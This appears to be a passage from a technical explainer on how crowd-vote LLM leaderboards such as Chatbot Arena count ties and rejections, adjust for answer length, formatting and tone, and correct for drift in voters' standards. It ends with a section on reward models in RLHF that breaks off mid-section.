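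Arena probably still uses the same rule. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company has recorded every change to its leaderboard methods in its changelog since July 2025. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog listed no change to how Arena counts ties or rejections. But LMArena didn't specify the rule for rejections when it introduced its Arena-Rank software. The example it gave loads the votes and fits the scores without first removing rejections, so the software must either convert them or drop them itself.

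Outside researchers treat these votes differently. Chen and colleagues count them as half-wins when they calculate model strengths. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) excludes them and counts only ordinary ties as half-wins. Stanford AIMS Lab scores them 0, the same as a loss. A zero reasonably records that an answer failed, but a Bradley–Terry fit would treat one model's loss as a win for the other. With the opening vote shares from the table of leads, the stronger model would lead by 15 points if the zeros counted as its losses and by 140 points if they counted as its opponent's losses.

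### Why the effect is uneven

If every lead shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. But if the anchor were near the bottom of the leaderboard, most scores would fall. If leads shrank by a fifth, for example, a model 100 points above the anchor would lose 20 points and a model 400 points above it would lose 80. Ratings would deflate even though neither the models nor which answers people preferred had changed.

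Counting indecisive votes as half-wins shrinks the rating gap between two models by an amount that depends on when they met. Suppose A and B never meet, but both face C. B faces C early, when 64% of votes are decisive, and wins 64% of those. A faces C later, when only 50% are decisive, and wins two thirds of them. On decisive votes alone, A rates 20 points above B. With half-wins included, A leads C by 58 points and B leads C by 63, so B ranks higher. If B had retired before voters became harsher, it would keep that advantage.

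Newer battles between A and C would only be averaged in with the older ones. If half of the votes between two models came when 64% of votes were decisive and half came when 50% were, the published lead in the first row of the table would be about 67 points. The lead would keep falling as more votes came in at the 50% rate, even if voters' standards had stopped rising.

The effect on the whole leaderboard is probably smaller than these examples suggest. Newer pairs of models are usually better, so voters don't necessarily reject both models more often than they did with older pairs. The votes from direct chats, which are always decisive, also widen leads. But small changes can matter near the top. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, chosen to have the greatest effect, could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena.

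Dropping the rejections would stop them from pulling scores together, but it would also discard information about whether the answers were acceptable. Bakshi and colleagues use another approach, the Davidson model, which gives ties their own parameter, ν. If d is the difference in strength between two models, the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the proportions

e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν

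If rejections count as ties, an increase in them can raise ν without changing the ratio between the two models' wins, so the stronger model in the table would keep its 120-point lead. But ν would have to vary over time to capture a gradual rise in rejections. Bakshi and colleagues found that a correction with four to six parameters, including some for ties, predicted unseen votes better than the plain method. Most of the improvement came from how it handled ties, and the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

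The participant in the Hugging Face discussion suggested counting "both are bad" as a win for human intelligence over both models. "Human intelligence" is a loose name, since no human writes an answer in these battles, but the idea fits the threshold model well. The acceptance threshold would act as a third competitor, which beats both models whenever a voter rejects them. If voters became harder to please, this competitor's score would rise, and the rejections would no longer count as evidence that the two models were equally good.

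## Adjusting scores for length, formatting and tone

Voters partly reward presentation when they choose between two answers. A long answer with headings and bold phrases can look more thorough than a short one that is just as correct. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control, which estimates how strongly length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the models' scores.

### The extended regression

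LMSYS's *Does style matter?* begins with two puzzles: why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience of them suggested. LMSYS suspected that style was part of the answer, and added four columns to the Bradley–Terry regression to find out. The columns record how the two answers differ in length, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models process), and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The prediction becomes

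P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

where a and b are the models' strengths, as before. Each z is the difference in one feature, and each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how strongly voters respond to that difference. If A wins some battles only because it writes more, the regression can now credit those wins to length instead of to A's strength.

LMSYS measures each difference as a proportion:

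z = normalised [(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)]

If A's answer has 520 tokens and B's has 500, the ratio is 20/1020, about 0.02. If A's has 40 and B's has 20, it is 20/60, about 0.33. The same 20 extra tokens count 17 times as much in the second case, which seems right because A's answer is twice as long as B's. The formula works less well for formatting, because one header against none gives the same ratio as ten against none. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic test with an AI judge, had adjusted for length earlier in 2024, but it scaled the plain difference in length, so 20 extra tokens counted the same whether the answers were short or long.

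LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The win rates these imply depend heavily on what "normalised" means, which the post doesn't explain. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 is a typical difference. If the standard deviation of the length ratio were 0.3, for example, the 40-token answer would have a feature value of 0.33 / 0.3, or about 1.1, and multiplying by 0.249 gives 0.28. Between equally strong models that format their answers alike, the odds of the longer answer winning would then be e^0.28, or about 1.32, which is a 57% win rate. The 520-token answer would win 50.4% of the time. Without any rescaling,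 the 40-token answer would win only 52% of the time.

On the usual reading, a typical difference in length is worth about 43 points on the Arena scale. Typical differences in lists, headers and bold text are worth about 13 points altogether, which is why LMSYS called length the dominant factor. The formatting coefficients are almost three times as large when the regression leaves length out. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, so the formatting coefficients then include some of the effect of length.

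### Which models rose and fell

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rose. On hard prompts, Sonnet moved up to share first place and Opus climbed from 14th to 7th. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose "substantially", but its overall rank stayed at 6 after the full adjustment, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

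The changes in rank don't fully fit the claim that length dominates. Across the twenty models that LMSYS lists, adjusting for length alone moved a model by 2.0 places on average, and adjusting for formatting alone moved it by 3.4. A coefficient measures how much a typical difference matters in a single battle, but how far a model's score moves also depends on how consistently the model differs from its opponents. Models may differ more consistently in formatting than in length, since the right length depends more on the question. LMSYS doesn't report the averages that would settle this, and ranks are a rough measure where scores are close together.

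### Tone and emojis

Chatbots' replies became more cheerful over the following months. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to cover tone and the number of emojis. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Positive tones had positive coefficients (0.029 for very positive and 0.015 for positive), while neutral and negative tones had negative ones (−0.026 and −0.043). The coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.004). The coefficient for length was 0.238, more than five times the size of any of these. When LMArena left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so about a third of that tone's apparent effect came from very positive answers being longer and more heavily formatted.

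The unadjusted win rates suggest a larger effect. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of almost 100 points. But these figures don't control for which model wrote each answer, and the models that wrote very positive answers may also have been better overall.

Tone can be hard to separate from content. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them and prefer the model that does. In those battles, a model that answers in a nasty tone is following the visitor's instructions well.

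When the adjustment included tone and emojis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, while Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. The Llama result is some evidence that the adjustment works as intended. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from LMArena that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the publicly released version to Chatbot Arena.

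### When the adjustment became the default

LMArena probably made style control the default on at least some leaderboards between April and mid-July 2025. Its April post still compared the adjusted rankings with an unadjusted "overall" ranking. By 26 August, style control must have been the default on at least some leaderboards, because LMArena announced that day that its search leaderboard would go back to ordinary Bradley–Terry. The changelog begins in mid-July and doesn't record the original switch, which suggests the switch happened earlier.

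A switch like this can immediately change a frozen model's published score without any new votes. GPT-4o mini, for example, would have dropped five places in 2024. Anyone who follows an old model across the change therefore needs to use either the adjusted or the unadjusted scores throughout. Arena publishes both, though the adjusted data have sometimes lagged behind the website. In 2026 the Hugging Face user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the dataset lacked a Gemini model from the site's top ten, and a member of Arena's staff added it by hand.

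Arena said it changed the search leaderboard because style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat, but it gave no figures. A regression on search votes would produce its own coefficients, so a difference in the size of the effects wouldn't by itself be a reason to drop the adjustment. Arena may have doubted what the coefficients meant for search. For example, a longer search answer may simply report more of what the model found. As of late October 2026, the changelog listed no return to style control for search, although Arena has used the same technique of adding columns to the regression to correct direct-chat votes for position and shared developer.

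### Adjusting for waiting time

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a rival leaderboard inside its chat application. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application occasionally asks people to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model. Scale AI fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, with Llama 4 Maverick's score fixed at 1000, and adjusts for length, formatting and the time each answer takes to load. It also adjusts for any advantage the model already in the conversation may have.

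Length seems to matter a lot on this site too. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After all the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, fell from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. Longer reasoning may make a model both slower and better, in which case adjusting for loading time removes some real quality from its score. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length fell from second place to seventh when loading time was the only control, but was third with all three controls.

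Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, interprets Arena's votes in almost the opposite way. He found that voters liked reasoning models less than other models with similar benchmark scores, and he attributes this to the reasoning models' slowness. That explanation is a guess because his data contain no waiting times, whereas Scale AI measured waiting times directly.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent plain text through the connection that Scale AI used, and they ranked lower than they might have with normal formatting. Adjusting for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth. This is probably the most convincing case for style control, because the missing formatting had little to do with the quality of the models' answers. However, adding the adjustments for length and tone returned o3 to ninth.

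### When length carries substance

The most familiar objection to style control is that better models may write longer answers because they have more to say. Liu (2026) looked for this effect in roughly 98,000 decisive votes from the 2025 data release by predicting the winner from eleven style features, without using the models' strengths. The predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the best predictor.

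Liu then looked only at battles between models whose overall win rates were within 5 percentage points of each other. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, so much of the apparent effect of length had come from stronger models that also wrote more. Style still predicted the winner 58.5% of the time, slightly better than chance. That accuracy is much too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

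Arena's regression already addresses this version of the objection, because it gives every model its own strength term. If one model always wrote twice as much as another, the regression couldn't separate the effect of length from the difference in strength. It estimates the length coefficient from variation between battles, based on whether A wins more often than usual when its answer is longer than usual relative to B's.

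An answer may be longer because it is more complete. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem where a model writes out its steps, which makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length coefficient then includes some of the value of being right, and the adjustment removes that credit from models that routinely write out their steps. LMSYS acknowledges this and calls its analysis "observational".

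Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer. With a length coefficient of 0.249, style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A with a lead of 27. The votes are equally consistent with half of the length effect really being completeness, in which case only 22 points should come off and A should lead by about 49.

The same ambiguity affects estimates of how much AI has improved. Caoui used English battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025 to estimate how much users value a model's intelligence (its benchmark scores, reasoning and context window) and its style (length, formatting, readability and tone). He then calculated how much users gained when the models of July 2025 replaced those of July 2024, and how much they would have gained if the new models had kept the average style of the old ones.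 The second gain was 61% of the first, and he attributes that share of the improvement to intelligence. The share was 71% for coding and 56% for practical advice.

If users like long answers partly because they are more complete, these figures are too low, because Caoui counts all the benefit of length as style. He says he checked what happens when length counts as intelligence instead, but the appendix that should contain the result is blank in the December 2025 draft.

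*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies Compar:IA, a public arena backed by the French government, and notes that the 2024 work on Chatbot Arena couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. It proposes checking whether adjusted rankings match independent tests of ability better than unadjusted ones do. In the Compar:IA votes, the effects of length, formatting and language overlapped heavily, and the two most stable predictors of a win were bold text and a varied vocabulary.

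*RSI Arena* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, based on 795 votes about ten models. The models' progress on benchmarks correlated at 0.73 with their unadjusted ratings and 0.72 with their adjusted ones, so style control brought the ratings no closer to the benchmarks. Models that wrote longer answers still tended to have higher ratings after the adjustment (the correlation fell only from 0.78 to 0.72). That could be because the better models in this group happened to write more. Ten models are too few for either comparison to detect a modest improvement.

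Benchmarks are an imperfect standard for this purpose, since a clear layout can make an answer more useful without making it more correct. Caoui found that tables helped most when people wanted information or practical advice, but could put people off in writing tasks. A single coefficient averages over these cases. If the adjustment removes credit for a helpful table, the adjusted score will understate how useful the model is for that kind of question.

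Randomised experiments would be more informative, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run some. To test formatting, the site could show some voters an answer as written and others the same words in plain text. Any difference in votes would come from the formatting. Length is harder to randomise, because it is difficult to shorten an answer without removing content.

### One coefficient for every year

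If Arena estimates one set of style coefficients from several years of votes, it assumes that voters' style preferences stayed the same. But voters might well have grown tired of long answers, much as scientific reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary within a few years.

Suppose the true length coefficient fell from 0.35 in an early period to 0.15 in a later one, and a fit to all the votes gives 0.25. Two equally good models both write answers one standard deviation longer than their opponents'. The first had all its battles in the early period, so style control removes too little of its length advantage and leaves it 17 points too high. The second had all its battles in the later period, so style control removes too much and leaves it 17 points too low. The resulting gap of about 35 points is roughly the distance between first and fifteenth place on the November 2026 board. If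 voters' taste had stayed the same, the adjustment would have given both models the same score.

The two published sets of coefficients look reassuringly similar:

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025, with tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The length coefficients differ by only about 2 points on the Arena scale for a typical difference in length, but this is weak evidence that voters' taste was stable. The 2025 regression includes tone and emojis, which can account for some of the effect otherwise attributed to the other features. LMArena doesn't say which votes it used, and if it refitted the regression on the entire record, the two estimates share many votes. Neither post gives margins of error.

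The answers also changed. In Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 tokens in 2024 to 995 in 2025, the number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18, and the share of answers with emojis rose from 2% to 15%. If LMArena divides by the standard deviation of the votes it has at the time, the unit behind the coefficients may have changed too. The proportional formula also treats a step from 100 to 200 tokens the same as a step from 1,000 to 2,000. People may welcome the first but not the second, in which case the coefficient would fall as answers grew, even if nobody's taste had changed.

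No published study seems to have estimated the coefficients separately for each period. Caoui had votes from both years but estimated a single set of tastes for them. Liu used only the 2025 votes, and his coefficients aren't comparable with Arena's because his regression doesn't include model strengths. *RSI Arena* found larger coefficients for lists (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17), but the contrast with Arena is no better evidence of a trend, because the site, voters and models were all different.

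Anyone could run the comparison with the public data, which include the full text of about 106,000 battles from 2024 and 136,000 from 2025, by fitting the same four features to each set with the same standard deviations. With roughly 66,000 decisive votes in the first set and 98,000 in the second, a change of little more than 0.02 in the length coefficient, or about 4 points for a typical difference in length, should be distinguishable from chance. Such a change could come from a shift in taste or in the mix of prompts, since LMArena reported that hard prompts and coding had become more common by 2025. It would therefore be best to compare similar kinds of prompt.

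The comparison should also use only decisive votes. Counting ties and rejections as half-wins shrinks style coefficients, just as it shrinks the gaps between models. In Caoui's English battles, the share of decisive votes rose from 62.5% to 72.5%. Under half-win counting, that rise could lift a length coefficient from 0.249 to about 0.29 even if voters' taste for length stayed the same.

If the coefficients differ between years, Arena could easily adjust for this by estimating separate coefficients for length, headers, bold text and lists each year, or by letting them change gradually, while keeping one fixed strength per model. This would protect the scores from changing tastes in those features. Other changes in taste, such as a growing dislike of invented sources, would still affect the models' strengths because the regression has no variable for them.

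### Why style control misses the acceptance threshold

All four features are differences between the two answers in a battle, so style that both answers share has no effect on the prediction. For example, the length feature is zero whether both answers have 1,000 tokens or both have 50, even though a voter might reject the first pair as bloated and the second as too thin.

A general rise in standards also cancels out, because it lowers voters' opinion of both answers equally. Style control can therefore adjust the kind of choices that Chen and colleagues found steady in 2024, but not the rising share of "both are bad" votes. Nor does it stop those votes from shrinking leads when they count as half a win for each model.

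Caoui's model does have a place for the threshold. It treats "both are bad" as a third option with its own value, r, much like the suggestion that rejections should count as wins for a third competitor. If the two answers have values u_A and u_B, which include their style, the odds of a rejection are

e^r / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

A more attractive style raises u_A or u_B and makes a rejection less likely, while a higher standard raises r and makes a rejection more likely without changing the odds between A and B. The standard r would have to rise by about 0.5, or almost 90 points on the Arena scale, to lift rejections from 15.5% to 23.3%, as in the fourteen frozen pairs that Chen and colleagues compared directly.

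Caoui doesn't estimate such a change in his main results, because he fixes the average threshold at zero in both periods. Rejections in his English battles fell from 18.8% in 2024 to 11.4% in 2025. With a fixed threshold, that fall implies that both answers in a typical battle improved by about 100 points relative to what voters would accept. If voters also became harder to please, the answers must have improved by more than that, and his estimate of the total gain is too low. The 61% that he attributes to intelligence is probably too low as well, since most of the missing improvement would have counted as intelligence rather than style. He writes that letting the threshold vary over time doesn't change his results, but that check belongs to the same blank appendix.

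## Keeping a fixed reference

Chen and colleagues propose a separate correction, called re-anchoring, for the shared rise in standards that style control misses. The leaderboard's operator measures how results change for models that have stayed the same, then subtracts that change from other models' results. The correction applies to absolute verdicts such as "both are bad" and does not change the Arena scores.

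Re-anchoring requires voters to judge the reference models again each month, so that those models' results can improve or worsen. Fixing one model's score, as Arena did with Mixtral 8x7B, can't replace this because a fixed score can't show a change.

### Subtracting the shared change

The operator first keeps some pairs of frozen models in the ordinary stream of battles. Each month it calculates how often voters reject both answers from these pairs, and how far that share has moved since a chosen base month. It then corrects every other model's rejection share for the same month:

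adjusted share = observed share − (reference share this month − reference share in the base month)

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of model M's battles in January and 23% in June, a rise of 8 points. Over the same months, the share for the reference pairs rises 7 points, from 18% to 25%. M's adjusted share for June is 23 − 7 = 16%, which is 1 point higher than in January. With 2,000 votes on M and 10,000 on the reference pairs in each month, the margin of error on this adjusted rise is about ±2.7 points. It is therefore not good evidence that M got worse, although the raw rise of 8 points would have looked like a clear decline.

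M has to face the same frozen opponents in both months, because stronger opponents would lower its rejection share even if M and the voters didn't change.

### The test on eighteen frozen models

Chen and colleagues tried the method on the eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly shifts from all the frozen pairs that didn't include it. They then subtracted those shifts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs and estimated the remaining trend. They left the model's own votes out of its correction so that the method couldn't succeed simply by subtracting a trend from itself.

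Rejections rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month before the correction and 0.19 after it, so the other models' votes accounted for about 86% of the rise. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. If only chance remained, about one model in eighteen should show a significant trend, so a few models probably drifted on their own. Perhaps a host changed its settings, or visitors' newer prompts suited some models less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reference set is enough to remove the drift. This slightly overstates the result, because 0.19 points a month still adds up to more than 2 points a year.

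The drift was therefore mostly shared, but the test doesn't show what caused it. Harder prompts, a new page layout or different visitors would affect all the models at once, and the subtraction would remove their effects just as well as it removes a rise in standards. This is convenient for an operator, who can correct the drift without explaining it, but it can also hide real problems. If the site lowered the maximum length of every answer, all the models would become less useful to visitors, and re-anchoring would subtract most of that loss.

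The choice of reference models also affects the correction. Rejections rose about 0.7 points a month faster in pairs of open-weight models than in pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. If an operator used only open-weight models as its reference, an unchanged OpenAI model could seem to improve by about 4 points in six months. Some of the difference between the groups may come from when each was active, but choosing reference models similar to the ones that need correcting would be safer.

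Monthly shifts can also be too coarse. The jump in rejections in the last week of the log came about halfway through the August data, so a single correction for August averages the days before and after it. That correction would subtract too much for a model that got most of its August votes in the first few days. Weekly shifts would avoid this, but they need more votes on the reference pairs.

### What the reference models cost

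Chen and colleagues don't estimate how many votes this requires, but simple arithmetic gives a rough number. If voters reject a reference set about 20% of the time, measuring the change in that rate between two months to within 1 percentage point takes roughly 12,300 votes in each month, or about two days of Arena's traffic in the summer of 2024. Measuring it to within 2 points takes a quarter as many.

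Those votes come from visitors who have just read two outdated answers. If 17% of a pair's battles ended in rejection at first, and that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, it would reach half after about 19 months. Visitors would have a worse experience, and Arena would have fewer battles left for new models, which need votes most.

The models also have to remain available, which rules out proprietary models that their makers switch off. For open-weight models, Arena would have to pay for the hardware and keep the hidden instructions and other settings the same. Arena's policy of retiring outdated models also makes re-anchoring harder, because it removes the old models that connect distant periods.

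Chen and colleagues say that Arena kept frozen references "by accident". By their list, 42 frozen models joined the battles in 2023, and only three remained in August 2024: Mixtral 8x7B and the June and November versions of GPT-4. All three had stable answer lengths, so they would have made a good small panel. The correction in the test instead used more than 2,000 pairs that entered and later left, each overlapping with others.

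An operator could plan such a relay by adding new reference pairs while the old ones are still running, then measuring the change on the old pairs up to the handover and on the new pairs after it. Errors would accumulate, however, so five handovers with independent errors of ±1 point each would add a combined error of about ±2.2 points.

### Showing the same answers again

Frozen models still receive new and perhaps harder prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, in which new voters in each period would judge the same stored prompts and pairs of answers. If verdicts then become harsher, the cause must be the voters or the way the site presents the answers.

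This design removes the cost of serving old models, since their answers are stored as text in a file. It also avoids the common problem of developers training new models on a fixed test, because no new model answers the prompts.

But visitors would have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask. On Arena, the voter normally wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted. A stranger may care less, or may not know enough to check the answer. An operator therefore couldn't show people today the 33,000 conversations that LMSYS released in 2023 and treat any difference from the original votes as drift, because those votes came from the prompts' own writers. To measure drift, the operator would need baseline votes from strangers too.

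Some stored answers would also become wrong over time. An answer that correctly named a country's president in 2023 may be false three years later, and a careful voter should then reject it, so the set would have to leave out such questions. Even a good set would gradually stop resembling what visitors ask, so it could measure changes in the voters but not how well old models handle new work.

Stored answers would also help investigate the cause of the drift. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI and others use weaker AI on matched tasks. Both groups then rate the same saved pairs of answers, with a follow-up later. If the people who used stronger AI rated more harshly, exposure to better AI would be the likely reason, and the follow-up would show how long the effect lasts. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking a panel of the same people to rate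 fixed answers at intervals. The panel could include people other than the enthusiasts who visit Arena.

### Asking two questions in each battle

Chen and colleagues also suggest replacing the four buttons with two questions. Voters would always choose between A and B, and separately say whether each answer is acceptable.

The second question would give each model its own acceptance rate. Suppose voters accept A's answers 70% of the time and B's 60% of the time. If the failures are independent, both answers fail in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of battles. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, the figure could be as high as 30%. The current button records only joint failures, so its data can't distinguish a weak model from one that fails on the same prompts as its opponent.

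The forced choice would capture preferences that voters don't record now. In the frozen-pair data, only 64% of votes picked a winner. If every vote had to pick one, the ranking would no longer depend on whether rejections count as half-wins, although many of the extra choices would be close to random.

The longer form would be more work for voters, and if it drove away more than 36% of them, Arena would collect fewer choices than it does now. Changing the buttons would also interrupt the historical record, because people may answer a direct question about acceptability differently from how they use "both are bad". Arena could measure that difference by randomly assigning visitors to the old or new form for a few months.

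Arena's battles inside direct chats already come close to a forced choice, but they don't ask whether the responses are acceptable, so the operator can't use these votes to track voters' standards. Asking about acceptability separately would measure those standards more cleanly, but it wouldn't stop them from rising, and the operator would still have to compare the results with a fixed reference.

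None of this has a published trial on Arena. Chen and colleagues tested only the correction with frozen models.

### Ratings that can change over time

Drift in the choice between two answers needs different tools. Fang and colleagues note that statisticians can replace each fixed Bradley–Terry strength with one that changes over time. The theory of such models is less developed than that of fixed-strength models, though *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) gives conditions under which ordinary Elo ratings follow the true ratings as they change.

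Chess has used ratings of this kind for decades. In Glicko, which Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, designed to be simple enough for tens of thousands of players, each player has a rating and a measure of its uncertainty. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) explains that Glicko treats skill as constant within a rating period and lets it wander at random between periods. The original rule for the passage of time, according to *glicko boost*, is

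new uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + c²)

up to a maximum of 350. If a player's uncertainty is 50 points and c is 30, twelve periods without a game raise it to about 115.

Glicko updates ratings forwards, from one period to the next. Coulom, in *Whole-History Rating*, instead refits every player's entire history at once, so that new games can also correct old ratings. The method assumes that a player's strength r changes between two dates by a random amount whose variance grows with the time between them:

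r(t₂) − r(t₁) ~ N(0, |t₂ − t₁| w²)

The constant w sets how fast strengths can change. If w is zero, each player has one fixed strength, as on Arena. Coulom compared several systems by how often they predicted the winner in 2.3 million games of Go on an online server.

| System | How it treats time | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | Adjusts ratings after games | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Also tracks growing uncertainty | 55.52% |
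| TrueSkill | Similar, with a chance of draws | 55.54% |
| Static Bradley–Terry | One fixed strength per player | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | Static, but old games count less | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | Strength drifts, full refit | 55.79% |

Whole-History Rating predicted results most accurately, but it beat a system with fixed strengths by only 0.12 percentage points, even though many of the players were beginners who improved a lot. Coulom considers static systems suitable for rating computers, and Arena would probably gain little predictive accuracy from abandoning fixed strengths.

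Arena could give retired models intervals that better reflect the uncertainty in their scores, which Singh and colleagues point out stop being updated. At the rate of change that worked best for Go, two years without a battle would add about ±200 points of uncertainty. The right figure for AI models is surely much smaller, but Arena's current intervals add no uncertainty for the time since a model's last battle.

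In *TrueSkill Through Time*, Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008) estimated every player's skill in every year from 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. They linked each year to the ones before and after, so later results also informed earlier estimates. Bobby Fischer's rating became very uncertain during his twenty years away from chess, then more certain as his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky approached. Bringing a retired model back for new battles would narrow the interval around its rating in the same way.

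### When a frozen model's strength seems to move

A frozen model's weights don't change, so if a time-varying rating system shows the model getting stronger or weaker, the cause must be chance or a change in the prompts, the rival models, the voters or the way the host serves the model.

In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, a time-varying fit to enough battles would show X's full 106-point swing against Y, which Arena's method averages out. But the curve would look the same if voters had come to dislike X's style, or if X's host had switched to a cheaper copy that made more mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare battles on similar prompts, check which model was served, or show voters stored answers again.

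The treatment of ties can also produce false movement. Dangauthier and colleagues found that a fit with one draw margin for everybody gave Spassky a higher skill than a fit that estimated each player's ability to force draws. Similarly, if Arena rejections were counted as half-wins, a time-varying fit would show two frozen models moving closer together as rejections rose, even though voters' preferences hadn't changed. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) makes the chance of a tie depend on the players' strengths, because draws in chess are more common among strong players. Rejections on Arena follow the opposite pattern, so an operator would have to model them separately from ordinary ties.

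No system based only on relative votes can detect a change that affects all models equally. Dangauthier and colleagues describe a version of this problem from Rod Edwards, who compiled historical chess ratings. If two equally good players learned the same new idea at the same time and played only each other, their results wouldn't show that either had improved. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that ideas spread unevenly among many players, so some improvement may still be visible. A rise in voters' standards that affects both answers equally doesn't show in the votes, so time-varying ratings would have missed most of the drift that Chen and colleagues found in 2024.

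These ratings would be more useful for products that change, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that can refer to successive versions. Arena could hold the strengths of frozen models constant and let only these products' strengths vary, which chess historians can't do because they have no frozen players. This would work only if voters' relative tastes stayed the same, so Arena would first need to let the frozen models' strengths vary too and check that the gaps between them stay the same.

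### Publishing two figures

Removing all the drift would make a leaderboard less useful to some readers. If people now use AI for work that needs more accurate answers, an answer that satisfied them in 2023 may no longer be good enough. Chen and colleagues accept that a measure of current satisfaction should reflect this, and suggest publishing it alongside one that uses a fixed standard.

For model M, the current rejection share in June would be 23% and the fixed-standard share 16%. A company choosing a model for its staff should look at the 23%, since its staff have today's expectations. M's developer, wondering whether an update has damaged the model, should compare the 16% with January's 15%.

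The two figures can differ much more over a longer period. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all Arena battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the current figure shows almost no progress. Subtracting the 17.8-point rise for unchanged pairs suggests that voters with May 2023 standards would have rejected both answers in only about 3% of the August 2024 battles, so the fixed-standard figure shows a great deal of progress.

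The 3% is a rough estimate because the 17.8 points have a margin of error of about ±5. The result could be anything up to 8%, and the lower end of the range is below zero, which is impossible for a share. Subtracting the same number of points from every model works badly once few rejections remain. Correcting the odds of rejection instead would keep the result above zero, but Chen and colleagues tested only subtraction.

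An operator also has to choose which voters' standard to fix. If voters have become harsher because they notice more errors, a figure based on 2023 standards is still useful for tracking change, but it isn't more accurate than one based on current standards. If the operator published the base month next to the fixed-standard figure, and moved that month forward every few years with an overlap, readers would at least know which standard they are looking at.

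## What drift means for reward models trained on crowd votes

Developers also use crowd votes to train AI models. People can't judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers first train a reward model, which predicts human judgments and gives each answer a score. They then adjust the main model so that its answers score higher. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Whether a change in voters' standards affects the reward model depends mainly on the kind of judgment it learns from.

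### Why a shared change in standards cancels out

A reward model is often a language model with an added output that produces a single number, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. For a prompt x and an answer y, that number is the reward r(x, y). Each training example contains a prompt, the answer that the voter preferred (y⁺) and the one that lost (y⁻). Training minimises the average of a loss that *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes as

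loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a difference into a probability. If the preferred answer has a reward of 2 and the other has 1, the predicted chance of the vote is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the rewards are the other way round, the predicted chance is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

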